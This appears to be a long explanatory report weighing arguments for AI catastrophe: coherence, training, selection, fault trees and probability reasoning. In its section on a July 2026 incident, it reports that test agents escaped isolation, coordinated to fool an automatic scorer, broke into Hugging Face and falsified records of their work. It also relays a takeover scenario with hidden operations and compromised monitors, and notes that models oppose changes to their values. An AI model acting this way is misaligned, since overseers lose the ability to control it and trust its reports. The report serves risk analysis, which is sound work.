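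- A 50% horizon is not a standard of reliability. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest.

The trend is also harder to interpret than a straight line on a chart suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

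A more basic problem is that the tests may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research, and that the length of task they could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, agents will take longer to become able to carry out long plans in the real world than the chart suggests.

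METR measures how well AI agents complete assigned tasks, which provides little evidence about the agents' own aims. An agent could complete a sixteen-hour task without having any goals about what happens after the task ends.

### What moved the agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

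Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

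OpenAI had told each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that the task is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found one that produced the right answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got the answers. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

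Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Most had more than one motive:

- 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 were looking for a solution to their task or for records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials.
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up.
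- 21 were interested in helping other agents.

The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials fits instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks sought the same means. Their interest in helping others is more surprising. Some agents risked their own chance of passing in experiments that could benefit only other agents, which is hard to explain if each was maximising its own score. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour.

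The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none tried.

This is strong evidence that trained agents can pursue an unintended aim competently and persistently in at least some settings. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of failure from ordinary incompetence by comparing an employee who steals from the company with one who gives a bad presentation. The setting was unusual, though, with many impossible tasks and tens of thousands of agents running at once.

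The evidence for stable long-term goals is much weaker. The agents' main aim came from the test, and they mostly directed their concealment at automatic checks, with little sign that they tried to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks these investigations should answer, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Breaking into one company's systems also does not demonstrate an ability to disempower humanity.

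The findings about motives are also provisional. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruiting more capable models and compromising the systems that monitor them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of its future AI. She thinks agents will probably be able to start such an operation within six months.

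Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communication and concealment helped them do so. Her scenario also requires an aim that lasts from one task to the next and gives agents a reason to keep the hidden operation going. The cooperation in July makes this easier to imagine, but her "halfway" is an impression of how far things have moved and isn't based on a defined scale.

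### Can developers correct what they train?

If training produces an unwanted aim, more training might remove it. Trained agency may also be limited to the task at hand. An assistant that works towards its user's goal, and changes goals when the user does, has no obvious reason to protect the old goal or to resist being turned off. Carlsmith himself finds it much harder to see how systems that don't seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, because they wouldn't fight people's efforts to stop them.

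Some of the July evidence supports this view. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and some of the agents that noticed waited or told the others. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

But local aims can add up to a longer project. Some agents passed on the information they had as their runs were ending, so the work could continue without them. Correction also requires somebody to notice the problem. Fortune traces the activities that led to the breach to May, two months before the attack. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones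 would have been harder to detect.

Retraining could make misbehaviour harder to detect. If developers penalise the cases they catch, a system can improve its score by behaving well or by hiding what it does. Better monitoring makes hiding less rewarding, but only where it detects what the system is hiding.

These replies give reasons to expect late or incomplete correction, but that alone would not be a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, a system would have to keep an unwanted aim through further training and across many tasks, and become too powerful for people to stop once they noticed. Training on longer and more open-ended projects might make such aims more likely, but we can't tell from the July incident how much more.

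Unlike the coherence argument, the argument from training depends on what developers choose to do. A developer can weaken it by setting shorter tasks, dividing work among specialised systems, or requiring human approval before an agent acts outside a test. These choices may make AI less useful, and Carlsmith notes that not everyone will be equally cautious about the risks. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding dangerous agents, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35%. Their choices aren't independent, though, since they copy one another and a government could impose the same limits on all of them.

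## How coherent trained models are

If no theorem settles whether capable AI will be coherent, researchers can still measure how coherent existing models are. But "coherence" has at least four meanings in this literature:

- Satisfying the axioms: the model's preferences are complete and transitive, and it ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- Giving stable answers: the model makes the same choice when someone repeats a question, rewords it or swaps the order of the options.
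- Making errors in one direction: when the model fails at a task, it fails in the same way each time.
- Carrying a plan through: the model keeps working towards a result until it gets there, as Carlsmith's account of power-seeking requires.

A system can be coherent in one of these ways and not in another. Someone who always prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples gives stable answers but violates transitivity. A good poker player bluffs at random, so they may play the same hand differently each time, yet every bluff serves the goal of winning. A clock that runs ten minutes fast always errs in the same direction without pursuing any goal.

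### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether utility functions can describe the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two events at a time and asked which one it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and repeated it with the options swapped. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which to ask about, concentrating on events that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

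This design avoids the problem illustrated by Shah's twitching robot. The options are ordinary events rather than whole histories of the world, so a model could easily answer in ways that fit no utility function.

Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each event a range of utilities, in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then:

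P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. If the kayak has a mean utility of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances to some of the model's answers, then check how well these predict the others.

Several results improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

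- The utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately.
- Circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events formed a circle, compared with the 25% we would expect from coin tosses.
- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. This held even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election.
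- Models more often gave the answer with the highest utility to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest did so more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that larger models' stated preferences are more transitive. The evidence for completeness is much weaker, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness and read the remaining cases as indifference. For example, when GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" regardless of which was option A. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference.

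But a preferential gap could produce the same answers. By EJT's test, a model that was exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car, whereas a model with a gap might keep answering "A" at $3,100 or even $5,000. The jump to $10,000 is too large to tell the two apart, so a model like EJT's counterexample could do well in this study.

### Changing the order and the wording

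Critics saw the tendency to answer "A" as a sign that the models had only weak preferences, or none. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and that utilities then fit many models' answers much better. They also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly across these variations.

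Changes that made the choice clearer had a bigger effect. According to a comment on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a later exercise with a similar method, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran several such variants. In one question, GPT-4o-mini chose between two outcomes, a person being saved from a terminal illness and the model receiving $30. It chose the money 68% of the time with the options in one order, but almost always chose to save the person when the order was reversed. Its explanations suggested that it was comparing the options as two pieces of news, without accounting for the fact that choosing the money meant letting the person die. When nostalgebraist spelled this out, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

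The study also claimed that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the reworded questions specified who would die under each option, the models' preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

The study's first author could not reproduce the $30 result and found that GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose the life. When nostalgebraist tried again, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. The first author also said that the team had meant the options to be read as news, so a new wording describes a different situation and may deserve a different answer. He accepted that the models do not have a single utility function, and reported that they valued different lives much more equally when allowed to reason before answering.

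That concession matters because the coherence argument concerns an agent that pursues the same utilities across situations, whereas the study shows that models answer consistently when asked in a consistent way. The study also measures what models say about hypothetical choices, such as whether to save a painting from a fire, and a model may well be able to tell these from real ones.

### Systematic and random errors

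In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

To find out, they gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its failures are entirely random.

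For example, suppose three systems each write a program ten times, and a test scores each program 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The error is the average squared distance between the scores and 1, the right result.

| Programs that work | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

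The system that succeeds nine times out of ten has an average result of 0.9. Its bias is 0.1, so squared bias accounts for 0.01 of its error and variance for the other 0.09. It has the highest error-incoherence of the three, even though it makes far fewer random mistakes than the system that succeeds half the time.

Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, and a related formula for multiple-choice questions. The other tasks were MMLU, a harder science test called GPQA, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question.

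On all these tasks, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one question about disconnection. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more random.

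Size had no such consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy MMLU questions and slightly more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

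Averaging several answers reduces the random part of a model's error. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it. Averaging is little help after an agent has acted, for example by deleting a file or sending an email.

### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong writer RobertM objects that the paper's definition of incoherence is not what people normally mean by the word. A system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it would almost never fail. A rock would count as perfectly coherent, as would a broken model that always gives the same answer. A commenter adds that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so perfect play would look incoherent on a test that counts any variation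 between attempts as error.

The table above supports RobertM on this point. It also resolves an apparent conflict with METR's finding that AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks. An agent can become much more reliable on long tasks while a growing share of its few remaining failures is random.

RobertM also thinks the abstract reports the results on model size selectively, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In another model family, Gemma 3, errors became less random as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. When the small models failed to imitate the algorithm, their bias came from a lack of ability, so it is little evidence about a system that can do what people want but aims at something else.

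In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of this and proposed calling what the team had measured "cross-sample error-consistency". The author said the team had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within one long attempt are related. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

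The result about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is unclear. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, it might come from the questions rather than the models. Perhaps only one or two answers to a question have a short, plausible justification, while a long chain of reasoning could lead to any of the possible answers. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. The finding that long attempts fail less predictably would still hold, but it would be harder to say how future models will fail on other kinds of task.

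### What this means for danger

If larger models do have more consistent preferences, that supports the coherence argument's conclusion but not its reasoning, because nobody was exploiting these models with money pumps. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another because their training data overlaps. The data could also be one source of the preferences' consistency.

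The danger of consistent preferences also depends on what they favour. In the same study, larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give them coercive power. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed later, which gives them some reason to resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist.

Hägele and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such accidents could kill many people, but taking over the world would require a long series of actions that build on each other, and random errors mostly cancel out. Someone who takes 100 steps left or right at random typically ends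 up only about ten steps from where they started.

A small bias can still add up over many steps. Suppose the walker steps right 60% of the time. By the paper's formula, each step is 96% random, yet after 10,000 steps the walker will be about 2,000 steps to the right, give or take about 100. Hägele and colleagues found some evidence against this kind of drift. A steady bias should make longer attempts less random, but they found that longer attempts were more random.

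However, they looked for bias where it was least likely. They believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they warn that bias could dominate as models improve if developers train for a badly chosen objective. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked towards fooling the same scorer, which is an example of this failure. RobertM adds that a model hiding its aims could look friendly and erratic throughout testing.

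A commenter who defended the paper replied that random failures are evidence against one common fear, that AI will become very good at achieving things before it acquires the right aims. Such a system should know the best way to pursue its wrong aim and take it every time. If it chose a new aim at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work. The commenter thought it fair to call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, since the models date from mid-2025 and the tasks had known answers.

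Another commenter on RobertM's essay doubts that consistency matters much. The commenter argues that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, in the sense that its parts work together about as well as they could, and a human may be more coherent than the first AI to surpass us. Yet an emerging civilisation of orcas would be much safer beside the worm than beside humans, and safer beside humans than beside the AI. Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable. A further reply argued that a sufficiently intelligent system can limit the damage its inconsistencies do, and may achieve more of its goals by pursuing them than by making them consistent.

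This is a good reply to the claim that a hot mess must be harmless, but it doesn't show that random failure is as dangerous as purposeful action. Humans have wiped out other species mostly through ordinary projects such as farming and hunting, which they carried out competently but which served no common goal. An AI with unrelated aims could wipe us out in the same way, as long as it stuck with each aim for long enough.

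## Which premises the routes share

An AI can be dangerous without consistent goals, but most of the case for catastrophe requires it to have goals of some kind. Refuting one route may weaken the others or leave them unaffected, depending on whether the routes are separate ways for catastrophe to happen or separate reasons to believe the same premise.

### Reasons for a premise and ways for catastrophe to happen

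Suppose someone who lives by a river expects their house to flood. They might have three reasons to think the river will burst its banks: forecasters predict heavy rain, snow is melting upstream, and a neighbour says the water is already rising. Or they might know of three ways for the house to flood: the river, an old water pipe and a hole in the roof. Removing one item from either list would still leave them grounds to expect a flood. But a high wall along the riverbank would make all three reasons irrelevant, while the house could still flood through the pipe or the roof.

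The coherence argument, the argument from training and most versions of the argument from selection are all meant to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The argument from competence takes this as a premise and is meant to show that people will lose to such AI, so it can't replace the other arguments if they all fail.

Only selection without agents plausibly avoids the need for goal-directed AI, because gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system were obedient.

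The reasons for expecting AI to have goals also overlap. Reinforcement learning is a form of selection, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* compares several predictions about what will motivate powerful AI: reward for its own sake, a mixture of context-dependent habits, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. These predictions compete, but they share an important justification, which is that a system with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. All of them would be weaker if training shaped behaviour much less than their supporters think.

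### Five premises

The routes to catastrophe draw on five premises. The table below is this report's own analysis. "Argued" means that a route depends on the premise and includes a reason for it. "Assumed" means that the route depends on the premise but the reason has to come from elsewhere.

| Route | Superhuman competence | Goal-directedness | Conflict with human interests | Opportunity to gain power | Failure to correct in time |
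|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Assumed | Argued | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Competence | Argued | Assumed | Argued | Argued | Assumed |
| Selection of power-seeking AI | Assumed | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Selection without agents | Assumed | Not needed | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Training | Argued | Argued | Argued | Assumed | Argued |

The coherence argument gives a reason for only one premise and relies on other arguments for the rest.

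The premise about competence requires only that AI as a whole become better than people at the work that gives people control. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent, or even as general as human intelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlling much of the economy and its weapons. Together, these systems might be more powerful than people. A proof that no machine can be much cleverer than a person would therefore not defeat the routes.

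In the rows where AI systems have goals, "conflict" means that those goals are at odds with human interests. In the gradual disempowerment row, it means that competition rewards things at odds with what people need. Making every AI system loyal to its owner would remove only the first kind of conflict.

The first conflict depends largely on instrumental convergence. *Contra strong coherence*, a LessWrong post, argues that anyone who stops expecting strongly coherent AI must also rethink instrumental convergence. The two ideas are connected, since the best-known theorems about power-seeking concern agents that maximise expected reward. But neither Carlsmith's account of power-seeking nor the result about retargetable systems requires such agents. Losing the coherence argument therefore weakens the premise about conflict but does not remove it.

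### A tree of "and" and "or"

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault tree analysis, a standard engineering method that the nuclear industry, among others, uses to find which combinations of events would cause a failure. The failure goes at the top of the tree, with its possible causes below. The failure continues upwards through an "and" gate only if every cause directly below the gate occurs, while an "or" gate needs just one. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that would produce the failure, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. The number of these sets is the number of distinct ways the failure can happen.

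Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

- it is possible for self-improvement to produce superintelligence;
- people create an AI that can start the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to make its goals safe fail;
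- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Coherence does not appear in any of these conditions. Omohundro's chess example appears under the fifth, as a reason to doubt that an AI would make its own goals safe. So coherence supports one condition in the tree and isn't a separate path to the top. Barrett and Baum chose not to estimate probabilities because they thought the conditions were too uncertain. They also assume that losing control of humanity's future is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas this report counts permanent disempowerment as one.

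No published tree combines the four routes, so the following one is this reference's own. Catastrophe requires all of these:

1. AI becomes better than people at the work that gives people control. (Shared by every route.)
2. AI systems, or institutions that rely on them, have enough opportunity to take power from people. (Shared by every route.)
3. People fail to correct the problem in time. (Shared by every route.)
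4. At least one of the following happens:
   - AI systems pursue goals, and those goals conflict with human interests. Coherence, training and selection are reasons to expect the goals.
   - Competition leads companies and governments to stop serving people, even though no AI system seeks power.

This tree has only two minimal cut sets. Both contain the three shared premises, and one adds AI with conflicting goals while the other adds institutions that stop serving people. Every route therefore fails if any shared premise is false, but the route through institutions remains even if AI systems never become goal-directed.

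Cappelen and colleagues list four "survival stories", two of which would block every route. In a technical plateau, researchers never work out how to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into it. Either would make the first premise false. In the other two stories, powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity. These two concern AI with dangerous goals and would not stop gradual disempowerment.

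The second and third premises are harder to defeat for both branches at once, because they involve different problems in each. A laboratory might be able to switch off any system that disobeyed it, but that would be little help to a country whose farms, banks and courts could no longer run without AI.

### Soares's list of what must go right

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a different case for disjunction in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Soares argues that survival is the small target, in reply to some readers who thought he saw ruin that way. He divides what has to go right for humanity to survive into three groups.

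The first group concerns the state of the world:

- there is some way to use an early, controllable AGI to stop others from destroying the world;
- a leading organisation knows of it and accepts it;
- that organisation has enough time to build, align and deploy its system, probably because it is years ahead or because all its rivals are cautious;
- governments don't get in the way.

The second concerns technical research:

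- people working on alignment have a central part in developing AGI;
- they notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it;
- they approach the problems productively;
- the work can proceed in parallel, or there is plenty of time;
- they can do much of it before there is an AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying a misaligned one for long enough.

The third concerns the organisations. Their teams must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and recognise warning signs. The people who see those signs may need a lot of influence. The teams must also avoid leaking the technology, giving away insights that would reduce their lead if shared, or splitting up in ways that spread the technology.

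If survival requires both A and B, the failure of either is enough for ruin, so each new requirement adds another way to fail. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, without counting deliberate misuse of AI.

He admits that the list is a simplification, since some items can compensate for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might remove the need for a team to work well together. The list also assumes that there is an alignment problem to solve under time pressure. Humanity might avoid that problem, perhaps by learning to copy human brains into computers first, though he is pessimistic about such alternatives.

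Most of the list describes ways people might fail to prevent or correct dangerous AI, so it expands the third premise in the tree. It doesn't show that AI will have dangerous goals or be able to act on them. A commenter complained that Soares hadn't even stated as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another participant replied that human intelligence is far from the limit of what is possible. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took about 72 hours to surpass 2,500 years of human thought about the game. This supports the premise about competence, though Go has fixed rules and playing it requires no money or allies.

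If AI systems were not dangerous by default, most of Soares's requirements would not be necessary for survival. His case is therefore disjunctive only for someone who already accepts the premises that make those requirements necessary.

Soares says that many things must go right, while Cappelen and colleagues say that one successful layer of safety is enough. Both can be correct, because survival might require only one of Cappelen and colleagues' four stories to come true, and the story in which people successfully align AI requires most of Soares's list. Much of their disagreement about risk therefore depends on how likely a technical or cultural plateau is.

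### When failures go together

Soares anticipates the objection that his requirements are not independent, and agrees that they are correlated, especially through humanity's general competence. A world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Listing more problems can't reduce the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about this, and cites the United States government's early response to COVID-19 as evidence.

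To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet all sixteen requirements above. Otherwise, it has a 70% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. The chance of meeting all sixteen is then about 10.3%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. The overall chance of meeting any particular requirement is 73%, so someone who multiplied sixteen of these 73% chances together would put the chance of survival at about 0.65%. With thirty-two requirements, the correct answer would still be about 10%, but the mistaken one would fall to about 0.004%.

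Correlation between safety failures can also increase the danger. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which each of four safety layers has a 50% chance of succeeding if the previous ones fail, so the chance that all four fail and AI destroys humanity is 6.25%. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not AI's political control over people who can still run their own lives. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the last two layers, alignment and oversight, may fail together because the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned.

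Grossi starts with a 50% chance that oversight would work, and splits it equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. He then considers three equally weighted kinds of oversight, which depend on aligned AI, on a ban on research, or on neither. This raises the chance of destruction to about 10.4%.

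This shows how easy it is to choose the wrong numbers for the original formula. It doesn't expose an error in the formula, which already makes each layer's chance conditional on the failure of the others. Grossi's numbers depend on giving equal weight to possibilities when he has no reason to favour one, a principle he acknowledges is controversial, but his more general point doesn't depend on it. One layer can also weaken another. If an accident leads countries to cut AI research and somebody builds a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date because of the cuts.

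If two independent routes each had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 51%. If either both or neither did, it would be 30%. The routes share at least three premises, so the chance would fall between these two figures. Even routes with no premise in common could be correlated, because rapid progress in AI would make several premises more likely at once.

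### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Assigning a probability to each premise in a tree and multiplying can go wrong. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

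*Multiple stage fallacy* identifies three mistakes behind forecasts like this, and each could affect an estimate of AI risk:

- The forecaster doesn't properly imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Someone who doubts that AI will surpass people should estimate the later premises by imagining a world in which it has, and in which their own expectations about AI have already proved wrong.
- The forecaster overlooks other ways to reach the result. Trump won enough delegates to make the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, unnecessary. Similarly, multiplying all five premises in the table leaves out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't need goal-directed AI.
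- People tend to choose probabilities near the middle. Five premises at 50% each give about 3%, and splitting each of them in two would give about 0.1%, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives the right answer if each probability is correct given the stages before it, so Yudkowsky goes too far in *The multiple stage fallacy* when he advises people not to reason this way in general. But those probabilities are hard to get right, and small errors compound. In the model of Cappelen and colleagues, the chance of destruction is one in 10,000 if each layer of safety has a 90% chance of success, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

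Soares's list is open to the same objection in reverse. If a pessimist slightly underestimates humanity's chance of meeting each requirement, a long list will make survival look almost impossible. His point about competence guards against treating the requirements as independent, but not against including unnecessary ones.

The reverse of this fallacy can occur when someone lists ways something could happen. When the ways are mutually exclusive, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances, so small overestimates add up. If ten scenarios each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%, but someone who guesses 4% for each will get 40%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that people rarely do this calculation explicitly. They just say the case "is disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

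Adding the probabilities of the four routes would be worse still, because the routes are not mutually exclusive. Developers might train a system to pursue goals, and competition might then spread it because it pursues them consistently. If that system took over, it would be one catastrophe, but it would count under three of the four routes. Four routes at 20% each would add up to 80%, but if they all described the same event, its probability would be 20%.

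### How disjunctive the case is

Some lists do describe separate ways for catastrophe to happen. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides events in which AI contributes to the death of all or nearly all humans into five types, according to who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity must avoid all five to survive, and the AI intends to kill in only one.

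Other classifications also allow for catastrophe without goal-directed AI. *TASRA* (2023), which covers a wider range of harms to society, has a category for harms from technology that no single institution is primarily responsible for creating. Gradual disempowerment fits this description well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates accidents and misuse from the danger of AI with misaligned goals. As an example of misuse, AI could help a small group design and make a deadly pathogen. The AI would need some expert knowledge, but it would not need to exceed human abilities in general or have goals of its own.

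Misuse would therefore add a third branch to the tree, and it might not need the first premise. But a taxonomy divides up the possibilities without showing that any of them is likely. Evidence that AI could help a terrorist make a virus isn't evidence that an AI would seek power for itself.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a list of ways to be destroyed may leave some out, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, while a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. For example, the second list might omit the possibility that many powerful AI systems are all misaligned but prevent one another from taking over. In terms of the tree, none of them would have the opportunity to gain power. Dung recommends using both methods and checking whether the results conflict.

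In a reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, it would be strange for the friend to stay away for some completely different reason. The comparison is less reassuring about AI, because we have seen many people skip parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. Dung's lower bound holds only if nobody has overestimated the listed dangers or counted the same one twice.

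The four routes are therefore much less separate than listing them suggests. They describe two ways for catastrophe to happen, and both depend on AI's competence, its opportunities and people's failure to correct it in time. The supporting premises offer more alternatives, with several reasons to expect AI to have goals and many ways for people to fail to correct it. The failure of the coherence argument removes one reason to expect goals and some of the support for instrumental convergence, but leaves both ways to catastrophe open. An argument that neither training nor selection will produce goal-directed AI would weaken the case far more, leaving only gradual disempowerment among the four routes.

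## How far credence should fall when one route fails

Someone who gives up the coherence argument loses one reason to expect goal-directed AI, and perhaps some confidence that such AI would be dangerous. How far their credence in catastrophe should fall depends on what other reasons they have. A simple formula makes this more precise:

P(catastrophe) = *s* × [1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)]

Each *r* is the chance that one process makes advanced AI goal-directed: *r*₁ for pressure towards coherence, *r*₂ for training and *r*₃ for selection. The product of the three terms in round brackets is the chance that all three processes fail, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds.

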